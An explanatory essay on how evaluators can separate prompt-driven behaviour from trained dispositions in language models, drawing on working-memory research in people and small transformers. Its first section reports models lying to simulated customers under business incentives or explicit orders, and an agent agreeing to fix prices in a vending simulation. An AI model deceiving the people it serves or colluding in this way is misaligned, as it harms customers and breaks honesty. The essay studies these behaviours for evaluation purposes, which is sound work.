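# Separating in-context adaptation from trained dispositions when evaluating model values

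## Two reasons a model may act as it does

When evaluators test a large language model for values such as honesty, its behavior has two possible sources. Training may have given the model a lasting tendency to behave that way, or the model may have inferred from the wording of the test which behavior the situation called for. Psychologists face a similar problem with people, who can follow a rule because they are holding it in mind or because long practice has made it a habit.

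*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that puts a model in the role of a customer-service agent. In one scenario, a shop's written policy entitles a customer to a refund on the original card, but the shop would prefer to keep the money. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer should get. Only cases where it answers correctly count, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation if it later denies that the customer is entitled to the refund. The model then receives a private business objective that favors the company but doesn't mention lying, and talks to a simulated customer. Under these conditions, MiniMax-M2.7 lied in 3% to 5% of cases, depending on how much the customer trusted the agent at the start, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never lied.

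These results have two possible explanations. The developers may have trained the model on so much honest conduct that it stays honest in every setting. Or the model may have responded to cues in the prompt, which contained a formal policy and a customer record and never asked for a false statement, so a reader could reasonably infer that the company wanted correct answers. In another setting of the same benchmark, where the prompt orders the agent to deny the refund and give a false explanation, MiniMax-M2.7 lied in 83% to 84% of cases and GPT-5.5 again lied in none.

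The contrast has several possible explanations. MiniMax-M2.7 may well have had a trained tendency toward honesty that a direct order overrode. GPT-5.5's record is consistent with broad honesty, a narrower habit of refusing explicit orders to deceive, or a guess that the scenario was a test. The prompt with the order also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so it is unclear which part led some models to deceive.

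### Weights, context and two kinds of learning

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine which text it produces. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, then adjust the weights using a smaller, chosen set of examples or feedback. They do most of the deliberate shaping of the model's conduct in this second step, called fine-tuning. The weights stay fixed during an evaluation, but the context varies from test to test. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), examples, documents and earlier turns of the conversation.

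In-weight learning is a change in behavior that comes from training. In-context learning is a change that comes from the context, without any change to the weights. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give the standard illustration of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then leaves "goodbye" for the model to complete. They argue that such lists of examples are a small part of a much wider range that includes instructions, explanations and roles. One early prompt improved translations with only a statement that a masterful French translator was at work. The wider sense matters for tests of values because a system prompt seldom contains worked examples of honesty. It more often contains a role, a tone and some facts about the employer, any of which could change the model's behavior.

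Training also produces a model's readiness to adapt. Lampinen and colleagues describe an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over many documents, and an inner loop of adaptation within each document. The outer loop produces the inner one because earlier parts of a document help to predict later parts. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), which tracks how this ability develops during training, adds that a model can reach the same answer either by reusing the pattern of the most similar example or by combining information from across the prompt.

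So no behavior comes from the context alone. When MiniMax-M2.7 obeyed the order to lie, the order was new, but the tendency to obey a system prompt was already in the weights. An evaluator can usefully ask how much of the result came from training and how much from the context.

### Three cases

A trained disposition is a tendency, stored in the weights, to act in a certain way. Saying that a model has one means claiming that its behavior follows a pattern across many contexts, including untested ones. A single honest answer is consistent with many different patterns. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) therefore holds that an artificial agent's psychological structure shows only when testers vary the conditions systematically.

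A model with a general disposition toward honesty tells the customer the truth about the refund in nearly any setting, even when the context doesn't favor honesty. A conditional disposition shows only when the context resembles part of the training data. If every example of honest service in fine-tuning began with the same header, the model might be honest when that header is present and careless when it is absent, even though the header gives no information about what anyone wants. In-context adaptation is behavior that the model works out from evidence in the present context and would not show without that evidence.

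| Case | What training fixed | What the context supplies | What the refund test would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition | Honesty across settings | Little | Honesty survives new wording and the loss of any hint that the company wants it |
| Conditional disposition | Honesty in the presence of a cue | The cue | Honesty comes and goes with the cue, even an arbitrary one |
| In-context adaptation | Skill at reading what a situation calls for | Evidence that the company wants honesty | Honesty weakens without the evidence and may reverse when the evidence does |

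Real models mix these. A harmful conditional disposition is a particular problem for safety work because it can go undetected until its cue appears.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes suggest which case applies. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes models running a simulated vending-machine business in competition with other agents. Two of Anthropic's models declined to fix prices, but for different stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that collusion was "probably against the rules". Elsewhere in the tests, Opus 4.8 noted that nothing in the simulation marked price coordination as forbidden, then raised its core drink prices by about 34% under an agreement with competitors. This looks like adaptation to what the model took the rules to be, but the evidence is weak because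 the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its behavior.

### Log odds

To weigh a trained tendency against evidence in the context, an evaluator needs a scale on which the two add up, such as log odds. Percentages don't work because a push that takes a model from 40% to 60% may barely change a probability of 1%. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 2% has log odds of ln(0.02/0.98) = ln(0.0204) = −3.89, and a probability of 50% has log odds of ln(0.5/0.5) = ln(1) = 0.

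Suppose a model lies 2% of the time by default, when the context gives no evidence either way. Evidence must add 3.89 to the log odds of lying to bring them to even. If the prompt contains two independent hints that lying is acceptable, and each multiplies the odds by seven, then each adds 1.95 to the log odds. The first hint raises the rate of lying from 2% to 12.5%, and the second raises it from 12.5% to 50%. The second hint looks more than three times as strong in percentage points, but the two are equally strong on the log-odds scale.

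In KnownLieBench, with a distrustful customer, MiniMax-M2.7's rate of lying rose from 3.1% under the incentive to 82.8% under the order, a shift of about 5.0 in log-odds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose from 53.1% to 85.9%, a shift of about 1.7. The two models ended at nearly the same rate, but the change of prompt had a much larger effect on MiniMax-M2.7.

A rate of zero has no finite log odds, so GPT-5.5's zero can't be placed on this scale. That zero also comes from at most 64 scored conversations at each level of customer trust. Zero lies in 64 independent trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. MiniMax-M2.7's 3.1% amounts to two lies, so the results from the incentive setting at one level of trust are too few to distinguish these models reliably.

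The other limit is that log odds add only when the pieces of evidence are independent. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of tasks, one neutral and one with an inducement to deceive, such as a reward or a gap in oversight. Claude Opus 5 deceived 58.7% of the time with one inducement but only 19.3% of the time with four in the same task, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many transcripts contained safety warnings, which suggests that the combined inducements had made the manipulation obvious. The experiment covered one model and one order of stacking, but it gives reason not to add up hints as though each affected a model independently.

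### Whether the test measures a disposition

In psychology, a test has construct validity when evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the trait in question. People who score high on an extraversion questionnaire, for example, should tend to be more outgoing in daily life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that many common tests of models' propensities lack this support. A propensity, in their usage, is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do if it tried (a capability). The tests they criticize describe a scene in a few lines, usually offer fixed answers, and use the model's response as a sign of how safe it is.

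That reading depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model's answers about a described situation carry over to how it acts as a working agent, with tools, memory and a long stream of messy input. The second is that its behavior in tested situations carries over to untested ones. A handful of trials can show that a car is safe to drive because a car behaves in much the same way from one road to the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see no ground for assuming such consistency in systems with such complex behavior, and add that a few serious lapses can change the judgment on a trait like safety.

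Small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that extra spaces, altered punctuation or a new order of examples can move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and that answers to moral dilemmas were as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles. Deliberate prompting can also shift a measured trait. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), prompts urged OpenAI's GPT-4o toward levels of risk aversion from −3 to +3, and its measured level moved from −2.16 to +2.37 with no change to its weights. Such a score therefore describes the model together with its prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that with an overly restrictive prompt, a test measures only how well the model follows instructions.

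Unstable scores are not enough to conclude that models have no dispositions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) cautions that they may also mean an instrument built for people does not suit models. Some behavior does hold steady. In KnownLieBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 lied in no more than 1.6% of cases at any level of customer trust, under both the incentive and the order.

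Evaluators can check a test's validity even without knowing a model's true values. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) recommends asking whether answers change as theory predicts, and the last column of the table above lists such predictions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose running the test on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to show the behavior. A test fails if it doesn't detect the behavior in these models. To separate dispositions from adaptation, the evaluator also needs to test a model without that training that behaves the same way only because of the prompt. If both models get the same score, the test measures the behavior but doesn't identify its source.

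### What depends on the answer

On the long, multi-step tasks in DecepEval, xAI's Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of neutral cases and OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol in 1.5%. With an inducement, the rates were 99.6% and 47.8%, although the facts, materials and tools in each pair of tasks were identical. A buyer who saw only the neutral rates would think the two models about equally honest. A low rate in a neutral test predicts how a model will behave in neutral settings, but it predicts behavior in other settings only to the extent that it reflects a general disposition.

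The remedy also depends on the cause. If the tendency to lie is in the weights, a better prompt may hide it, but it can return with the next prompt, so the developer has reason to retrain the model. Retraining can work, since fine-tuning toward honesty significantly reduced lying under the incentive in the KnownLieBench experiments. If a company's own prompt gave the model a reason to lie, the company can rewrite the prompt. Retraining makes sense in that case if the developer wants the model to resist such prompts from anyone. If the disposition is conditional, the developer should look for the cue first, because fine-tuning on examples that never contain the cue may leave the behavior it triggers unchanged.

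Finally, the source of a behavior limits what a developer may claim about safety. Such claims are starting to have official uses. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the EU AI Code of Practice suggests taking propensities into account. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that outputs that evaluators approve of cannot establish alignment on their own, and asks for evidence that the underlying dispositions stay stable under disturbance, unfamiliar conditions and changing incentives. By that standard, MiniMax-M2.7's results support the claim that it seldom lied to simulated customers, in English, when it had a business reason to lie and no order to do so, but not the broader claim that it is honest.

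## How experiments on people separate working memory from slow learning

Psychologists distinguish a rule that someone is holding in mind from a habit built by long practice by overloading working memory and measuring what remains. In *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Are Intertwined*, Yoo and Collins describe working memory as a limited-capacity process that briefly holds information in mind for use in thought and action, and reinforcement learning as a process that gradually combines a history of rewards into a stable way of choosing. They warn that researchers use "reinforcement learning" for a type of behavior, a brain network and a family of algorithms, and that a task involving the behavior need not depend on the network or the algorithms, which matters for the experiments described here.

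### The set-size task

Anne Collins and Michael Frank introduced the task in 2012. Participants see one picture at a time, such as an elephant, and press one of three keys. They then see whether the key was correct. Each picture has one correct key, which stays the same for a whole block of trials, and participants find it by trial and error. Each new block uses new pictures. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reports that 79 people in the original experiment completed 18 blocks, each with two to six pictures.

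The number of pictures in a block is the set size. In the versions of the task that Collins analyzed in 2025, including the original, each picture appears 10 to 15 times, mixed in with the others. The order of the pictures varies the delay before a picture returns from 1 to 2n − 1 trials, where n is the set size, so the longest delay is 3 trials with two pictures and 11 with six.

Larger sets and longer delays both make working memory less reliable. Most people can't reliably hold six pictures in mind, and they have time to forget a picture when many others appear before it returns. Neither should affect a slow process that adjusts only the response to the picture on the screen, because each appearance of the elephant provides the same practice however many other animals are in the block. If people learned only in this way, their accuracy on the fifth appearance of a picture would be the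 same in a block of two pictures as in a block of six.

When people have two pictures to learn, they are close to perfect almost at once, but with six their accuracy climbs gradually. In *Working Memory Load Strengthens Reward Prediction Errors* (2017), Collins, Ciullo and colleagues measured separate influences on accuracy in 26 people. Participants were more likely to be right about a picture the more often they had been right about it before, and less likely when the set of pictures was larger or the delay was longer. Set size and delay mattered less once a participant had given many correct answers, as expected if control passes from working memory to a slower process.

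A two-process model fitted better for 21 of the 26 participants than a single slow process that learned at a different speed for each set size. The single process could produce similar curves, but it would need six separate learning rates, with no reason given for why they should differ.

### The equations

The two-process model gives each combination of picture and key a value Q, which starts at 1/3 because one key in three is correct. After each key press, the slow process updates the value of that key:

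Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the key was correct and 0 otherwise, and the learning rate α controls how far Q moves on each update. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. With α = 0.02, one correct press raises Q from 0.333 to 0.347, and ten in a row raise it to 0.455.

The working-memory store holds a second number, W, for each picture and key. Its learning rate is 1, so W takes the value of r after a single trial. On every trial that doesn't involve that picture and key, W drifts back toward its starting value:

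W ← W + φ(1/3 − W)

In *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay*, Rmus, He and colleagues (2023) estimated the decay rate φ at 0.174 for younger adults. At that rate, a memory keeps 83% of its strength after one intervening trial and 38% after five. In older adults φ was 0.324, which leaves 14% after five trials.

A standard formula, the softmax, then turns each set of numbers into choice probabilities. For the slow process, the probability of a key is exp(βQ) for that key divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all three keys. When β is large, small differences in value have a large effect on the probabilities. If the person has not tried the other keys, a slow process with α = 0.02 and β = 25, the setting Collins used in 2025, picks the right key 41% of the time after one correct press, 49% after two and 91% after ten.

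Finally, the model mixes the two sets of probabilities:

P(key) = w × P(key from working memory) + (1 − w) × P(key from the slow process)

w = ρ · min(1, C/n)

C is the number of pictures that working memory can hold, n is the set size, and ρ is the person's overall reliance on working memory. Suppose C is 3 and ρ is 0.9. With two pictures, C/n is 1.5, which the formula caps at 1, so w is 0.9. With six pictures, C/n is 0.5, so w falls to 0.45. The table adds the assumption that working memory gives the right key 95% of the time when it is in use.

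| Set size | Weight on working memory (w) | Accuracy after two correct presses | Accuracy after ten correct presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.675 | 80% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.45 | 70% | 93% |

The gap between the smallest and largest blocks shrinks from about 20 percentage points to about 2, because the slow process catches up. The fitted models also include details the table omits, such as random slips and a tendency to press the same key twice in a row.

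Separating the two processes can change how researchers explain a learning problem. In the experiment by Rmus and colleagues, younger adults answered 74% of learning trials correctly and older adults 60%. In the two-process model, faster decay in working memory accounted for most of this difference, which could otherwise look like slower learning in old age. Senta, Bishop and Collins (2025), in *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems*, studied people with high physiological anxiety, who also did worse at the task, and traced their difficulty to both processes. When they left working memory out of the analysis, at least part of the difficulty appeared to come from random choice in nine of the ten models they tried.

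### A surprise test after working memory has faded

During learning, both processes can influence every key press, so researchers have to estimate the slow process's contribution by fitting a model. Collins (2018), in *The Tortoise and the Hare*, looked for this contribution more directly by testing people after working memory could no longer help.

The analysis included 85 students, who learned eight blocks of three pictures and six blocks of six. They then spent about 11 minutes on an unrelated memory task before taking a surprise test on 54 of the pictures, 18 from small blocks and 36 from large ones. The test showed each picture four times, and the students pressed the key they thought was right. They got no feedback, so they couldn't learn from the test itself. Working memory can't hold 54 associations for ten minutes, so Collins took the answers as a measure of slow learning.

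By the end of the learning phase, 66 of the 85 participants were more accurate on pictures from small blocks. Participants had also earned more rewards on those pictures, so a slow process unaffected by load would have preserved that advantage, or at least not reversed it. But in the surprise test, 58 of the 85 did better on pictures from large blocks. The difference was even larger when Collins counted only pictures that a participant had answered correctly the last six times they appeared, so unequal success at the end of learning did not cause it.

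Later experiments found a smaller loss under high load, though not always a full reversal. Among the 164 people tested by Senta and colleagues, accuracy during learning was 85% for sets of two pictures and 75% for sets of six. In the surprise test, accuracy averaged 65.2% and showed no significant trend with set size, so it fell by roughly 20 percentage points for sets of two and 10 for sets of six. Rmus and colleagues also found a bigger drop for set size 3 than for set size 6, in both younger and older adults.

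However, larger sets reduced memory performance in *From Learning to Retention*, which varied both set size and the pause between trials. Longer pauses improved retention. In the earlier experiments, a larger block also spread the appearances of each picture further apart, so some of the apparent benefit of load may come from spacing. The paper's comparison also includes episodic memory, the memory for particular events, which may help people in a delayed test.

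### Weaker prediction errors under low load

Collins's explanation for the reversal is that working memory interferes with slow learning by making rewards less surprising. If someone already remembers that the second key is right for the elephant, the reward for pressing it is no surprise, and a process that learns from surprise has little to learn. In the model, both memory and slow learning contribute to the expected reward:

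prediction error = r − [wW + (1 − w)Q]

Suppose the correct key for a picture has a slow value of 0.36 and a perfect memory trace (W = 1). With two pictures and w at 0.9, the expected reward is 0.936, so a correct answer produces a prediction error of 0.064. With six pictures and w at 0.45, the expected reward is 0.648 and the error is 0.352. The same correct answer therefore changes the slow value more than five times as much with six pictures as with two. A person who gets everything right in an easy block may be storing very little for later.

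Brain recordings support this account. Collins and colleagues scanned people while they learned blocks of one to six pictures. Their analysis of 21 participants focused on the striatum, a region deep in the brain where activity tracks reward prediction errors. This signal was weaker when blocks had fewer pictures (p = 0.026), and the effect was stronger in people whose choices suggested a heavier reliance on working memory. The sample was small and the result modest, but *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* found the same increase in the striatal signal under load in a different learning task. In *Neural Index of Reinforcement Learning Predicts Improved Stimulus-Response Retention*, Rac-Lubashevsky, Cremer and colleagues combined recordings of the brain's electrical activity with two surprise memory tests. A neural marker of reinforcement learning predicted better retention under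 high load.

Behavior alone doesn't show how working memory interferes with slow learning. A model in which working memory lowers the learning rate, rather than changing the prediction error, fitted the choices in the 2018 experiment about equally well. Collins preferred the prediction-error version because it agreed better with electrical recordings. In both versions, set size affects how much the slow process learns as well as how much it contributes to the next choice.

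### The repeated errors

Until then, the researchers had assumed that the slow process learns the value of each key from rewards. In 2025 Collins tested that assumption on seven datasets with a total of 594 participants. Six datasets, with 560 people, used the standard task. These people included the 79 participants from 2012, 300 people aged 8 to 30, and 49 patients with schizophrenia alongside 36 matched controls. The seventh dataset had 34 participants and used unreliable feedback.

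The test depends on having three keys, so that each picture has one right key and two possible mistakes. Suppose the second key is right for the elephant, and a participant has already pressed the first key twice and the third key once. If the participant makes another mistake, it should more likely be the third key, because the first has led to more bad results. For every error, Collins counted how often the participant had made that same error before and how often they had made the other one.

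In all six standard datasets, people tended to avoid the mistakes they had made more often. The tendency was strong in small blocks and weakened as set size grew. At set size 6, it had disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets, it reversed late in learning in large blocks, where people were more likely to repeat an old error than to make the other error. Random pressing can't explain this, because enough randomness to hide the effect would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

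The surprise test in Collins's 2018 experiment showed a similar pattern. When participants got a picture wrong, 73% of their errors were on the wrong key they had pressed more often during learning.

A process that learns values should instead make people less likely to repeat a mistake. In the equation for Q, two presses of a wrong key lower its value from 0.333 to 0.320. With β at 25, the slow process would then choose that key 26% of the time, down from 33%. Collins also tested a version in which the slow process learns only from correct answers and leaves Q unchanged after errors, but it still predicted too much avoidance of past mistakes. Working memory keeps some influence even with six pictures and steers people away from recent mistakes, so the slow process has to favor those mistakes to cancel that influence.

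Collins therefore replaced Q with a habit strength, H, which moves toward 1 whatever the outcome:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

Now two presses of a wrong key raise its strength from 0.333 to 0.360, and the slow process would choose it 49% of the time. In the best-fitting version of the model, pressing a wrong key can raise its strength by less than pressing the correct key does, but still raises it. The slow process therefore strengthens whichever key a person pressed when the picture appeared, whether or not it was correct.

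This combination of working memory and habit fitted all six standard datasets better than working memory combined with value learning, and it reproduced the pattern of errors. Collins checked several other explanations, including a general preference for one key and forgetting in the value learner, but none reproduced the errors. The habit model also fitted better in the seventh dataset, where the correct key brought positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time, depending on the block. That result is stronger evidence than its small sample suggests, because unreliable feedback gives people a reason to average rewards over many trials.

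Collins simulated a choice between two options that pay off with different probabilities. On its own, a habit process that ignores outcomes performed at chance. When working memory contributed to half of the choices, the habit process came to favor the better option. Working memory stores which option has just paid off and makes that option more likely to be chosen, and the habit process strengthens whatever is chosen. The result looks much like value learning. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), a summary of a talk by Collins, describes it as "mimicking RL without computing values". A task with only two options can't distinguish this process from value learning, because there is only one wrong option to choose.

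### Whether the slow process still tracks reward

The evidence against value learning is strongest for the choices people make during this task. Collins accepts that a model combining working memory, habit and value learning can also reproduce the errors, although it fits no better once one allows for its extra complexity. Another version of reinforcement learning might explain the errors too. Reliable feedback might discourage people from learning values, but Collins thinks this unlikely, partly because the habit model still fit best when feedback was unreliable.

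If slow learning ignores outcomes, it is less clear why prediction errors in the striatum change with load and predict retention. Collins suggests that the striatum may support a deliberate, memory-based kind of reinforcement learning while habits form elsewhere, or that value learning does occur but has little effect on behavior in such tasks. The evidence on dopamine, the chemical messenger usually associated with prediction errors, is inconclusive. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* links it to slow learning, but the paper's model defines the slow process as a value learner from the start. Collins cites other recordings in which some dopamine signals resemble the habit computation.

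Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026) come closest to a published reply in *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*. They argue that choices alone carry too little information to separate the processes, because working memory and slow learning usually favor the same key. Response times can help, since slow learning should make people faster gradually, while a fresh memory should make them fast at once. Their model of both choices and response times kept a slow value learner, with a learning rate of 0.0073 in healthy participants. When they set that rate to zero, the model no longer matched people's accuracy or speed.

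Bera and colleagues then used the values from the learning phase to predict a later test in which people chose the more rewarded of two pictures, without fitting anything to the test data. The model fitted to both choices and response times underestimated accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on average, while a model fitted only to choices overestimated it by 4.9. Earlier analyses had found that people with schizophrenia had impaired working memory but normal slow learning. With response times included, Bera and colleagues found that slow learning was reduced as well.

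This is a fair warning about model comparisons based on choices, including Collins's, but it does less to support value learning. Removing the slow process shows that the model needs one, but that process could be a habit, which would also build up gradually and speed up responses. The test with pairs of pictures is better evidence, because people had to judge which picture had brought more reward, though the most rewarded pictures were also the ones they had answered most consistently. Bera and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a habit process, and their own estimates show people giving less weight to negative feedback than to positive. Collins's count of repeated errors also doesn't depend on fitting a model.

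Both sides agree that set size separates a fast, limited process from a slow one, but they disagree about what the slow process is. More data on set size alone would not have revealed the problem. For years researchers identified the slow process mainly as what remained when load overwhelmed working memory, and value learning was a reasonable name for it because people did end up choosing the rewarded keys. To test that interpretation, Collins needed a separate measurement on which a value learner and a habit would give opposite results. Any parallel with neural networks needs a similar test. If a model stays honest when its context is overloaded, something in the weights is probably responsible, but it could be a general disposition toward honesty or a much narrower habit of giving the answers that were common in training.

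## What carries over from people to language models

An evaluator who uses load on a language model has to assume that crowding the context weakens the context's influence on behavior, as a larger set of pictures weakens working memory, and that it doesn't change the model's trained dispositions. Experiments on small neural networks support the first assumption but don't test the second.

### A network that learns in both ways

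Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, worked with small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They first trained the networks on 12,000 short tasks, each with its own rule and labeled examples, until the networks could work out a new task's rule from its examples alone. They then tested the networks on new tasks. With frozen weights, the networks could succeed only by using the examples in their context, but when the weights were allowed to change, they could also learn from errors by updating those weights (in-weight learning).

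In one task, the network had to sort items into two categories. The items varied on two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line, with eight values each, which made 64 items. The network saw 32 of them with labels and had to classify the rest. In the rule-like version, one feature determined the category. For example, short lines might belong to A and long lines to B. In the rotated version, the boundary ran diagonally, so the category depended on both features. With frozen weights, the networks did well on rule-like tasks and struggled on rotated ones. When the weights could change, errors on the rotated tasks led to large weight updates, through which the networks learned the labeled items.

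Another task paired colored animals with places on a five-by-five grid. Color determined the column and animal determined the row, or the reverse. The network saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to place the other 16. Networks that could learn only in their weights memorized the nine but failed on the rest. Networks that could also learn in context placed nearly all the new combinations correctly, provided the examples were grouped by color or animal. People also do better with grouped examples. In the human study this task was based on, 47 of 58 participants could place new combinations after seeing the examples grouped, compared with 36 of 60 who saw them in mixed order.

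The networks' preference for grouped examples is weak evidence that they resemble people, because all the tasks in their initial training had grouped examples. However, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older language models without this training, showed the same preference on the grid task. Both models also did much worse when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid.

### Blocking attention as a stand-in for load

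To imitate load, Russin and colleagues blocked a network's attention to each example in the context with a set probability. At higher probabilities, the networks generalized less well from the context, learned more slowly and made more errors during learning. The researchers then removed the context and tested the networks on examples from training. Networks that had learned with more of their context blocked did better on this test. People in Collins's surprise test showed a similar pattern, remembering more of what they had learned in large blocks than in small ones.

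The trade-off follows from how training changes weights. After each answer, the standard method pushes up the correct answer's score in proportion to how far its probability fell short of 1. If the examples in the context let the network give the correct answer a probability of 0.98, the shortfall is 0.02 and the weights barely change. If blocked attention lowers the probability to 0.30, the shortfall is 0.70 and the push is 35 times as strong. Over many repetitions, the network with blocked attention stores the association in its weights, where it remains after the context is gone. The other network stores little because it gets its answers from the context.

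Collins explained the human pattern in much the same way, through weaker prediction errors, but people and networks may show the same trade-off for different reasons. The network learns from errors by design, whereas Collins later found that people's slow process seems to strengthen whatever key they pressed, right or wrong. Blocking attention also differs from raising set size, because it hides some examples instead of giving the network more to keep track of.

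### What decides whether context or weights win

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe a simplified model with two predictors and a gate between them:

prediction = α × g(question) + (1 − α) × h(context, question)

The in-weight predictor, g, ignores the context and answers from what the network learned about the question in training. The in-context predictor, h, averages the labels of examples in the context, giving more weight to those that resemble the question. The gate, α, can take a different value for every input. Ideally, it is 1 when g has the lower expected error on new data and 0 when h does. Chan and colleagues show that a gate trained by ordinary methods comes close to this ideal, because each new training example tests both predictors before the network learns from it.

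More training on a question makes g more accurate, but it doesn't remove misleading labels from the context. Suppose there are ten possible labels and the context contains eight examples, two of them with the wrong label for the question. If h weighs all eight about equally, it gives the right label a probability of about 74%. Its error, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.30. The main term in Chan and colleagues' upper bound on g's excess error is 4.5 × ln(N)/N, where N is the number of times the question appeared in training. This term is 1.04 after 10 appearances, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000, and it falls below h's error at about 60. With one wrong label instead of two, h's error is 0.14, and g needs about 160 appearances to match it. These figures leave out smaller terms, so they illustrate the pattern but don't predict when a real network would switch.

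Small transformers followed this pattern. Chan and colleagues trained them on five common and five rare categories, then shifted the labels in the test so that memorized answers would be wrong. As the training set grew, the networks stopped using the context, sooner for common categories than for rare ones. When noisier inputs made the categories harder to memorize, the networks kept using the context. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, on eight questions about where people live. When the prompt gave a different, invented city for a person, the original model always answered with that city, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized one. Eight facts make a very small test, but it shows the same competition in a real language model.

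In the human model's mixture, reliance on working memory falls as set size rises because memory can hold only a few pictures. The gate in Chan and colleagues' account instead reduces reliance on the context when the context is a worse guide than the weights. Adding material to the context might therefore have no effect if the useful examples remain easy to find.

### Experiments that shift the balance

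In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave people and transformers the same task. Participants saw a ring of pictures and numbers and had to give the number that went with the picture in the center. During training, the right answer was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring, so participants could either discover this rule or memorize the number for each picture.

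When all the training pictures were equally common, people scored 86% on new pictures, which required the rule, but only 7%, about chance, on familiar pictures when the ring didn't help. When a few pictures dominated training, they scored 17% on the new pictures and 97% on the familiar ones. Transformers changed in the same way. Accuracy at the end of training was about the same for all the groups of people, so it didn't show which strategy they were using. An evaluator faces the same difficulty with a model that behaves well in an ordinary test.

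The training data also shifted answers on trials where memory and the ring conflicted. When training was half varied and half repetitive, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both strategies. The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who began with varied pictures got better at using the rule and still memorized the common pictures later. When the training data changed, transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned earlier.

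Making a network forget can also shift the balance. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied embeddings, the weights that store what a model has learned about each token. A model can infer that "dog" is a noun from its embedding or from its place in a sentence, and in a sentence such as "The happy is dog" these clues conflict. In BERT, an older family of language models, the internal representations depended more on the word and less on its position as training went on. In small networks, the researchers reset all the embeddings every 1,000 training steps, which made memorized information about words unreliable. The networks then kept using position, even for tokens they had never seen. Resetting the embeddings only early in training produced networks that used memory for common words and context for rare ones.

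Other work suggests why the two strategies interfere with each other. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer in which learning was concentrated in four components of the weights. Three supported in-context learning, one memorized associations, and they competed during training. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict to standard transformers representing the context and the question in the same internal space. A modified network that encoded them separately did well at both kinds of learning, though only on small artificial tasks. If this explanation is right, an ordinary language model has no separate store for its context that an evaluator could overload without affecting anything else.

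### Where the analogy fails

People keep learning throughout the set-size task, but a language model's weights stay frozen during an evaluation. Load may cause many errors, but it can't strengthen a disposition the way blocked attention did in Russin and colleagues' networks. If an evaluator fills a model's context and then starts a new conversation without that context, the model returns to its default behavior. This makes testing easier in one respect, because the test can't change the disposition it measures.

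A model can still seem to form habits within a single conversation, because its earlier answers become part of the context. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes programming agents that, as their conversations grew longer, repeated tool calls that had already failed. This looks like the repeated errors in Collins's data, but the agents' weights had not changed.

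A model's context also isn't limited to a few items, and some current models accept a million tokens or more. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) used the n-back task, in which a participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. GPT-3.5's performance dropped sharply by n = 3, much as people's does, and the researchers concluded that it had a similar capacity limit. But GPT-4 did far better in the same study, and they didn't test it beyond n = 3. The GPT-3.5 result describes one early chatbot and is now of historical interest.

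The closest match to set size in more recent models is in *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025). Wang and Sun gave models a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "tools", and asked for the latest word in each. Accuracy fell steadily with each doubling of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were older words from the same category. To separate this interference from the effect of input length, they kept the stream the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with 46. Reporting more categories also requires a longer answer, which may account for part of the drop.

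Larger models resisted interference better, while the size of the context window made no significant difference. Telling models to ignore the outdated words barely helped. Wang and Sun compare the limit to human working memory. In similar experiments, however, people's accuracy levels off after a certain amount of interference, while the models' accuracy kept falling. The tested models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle far more updates.

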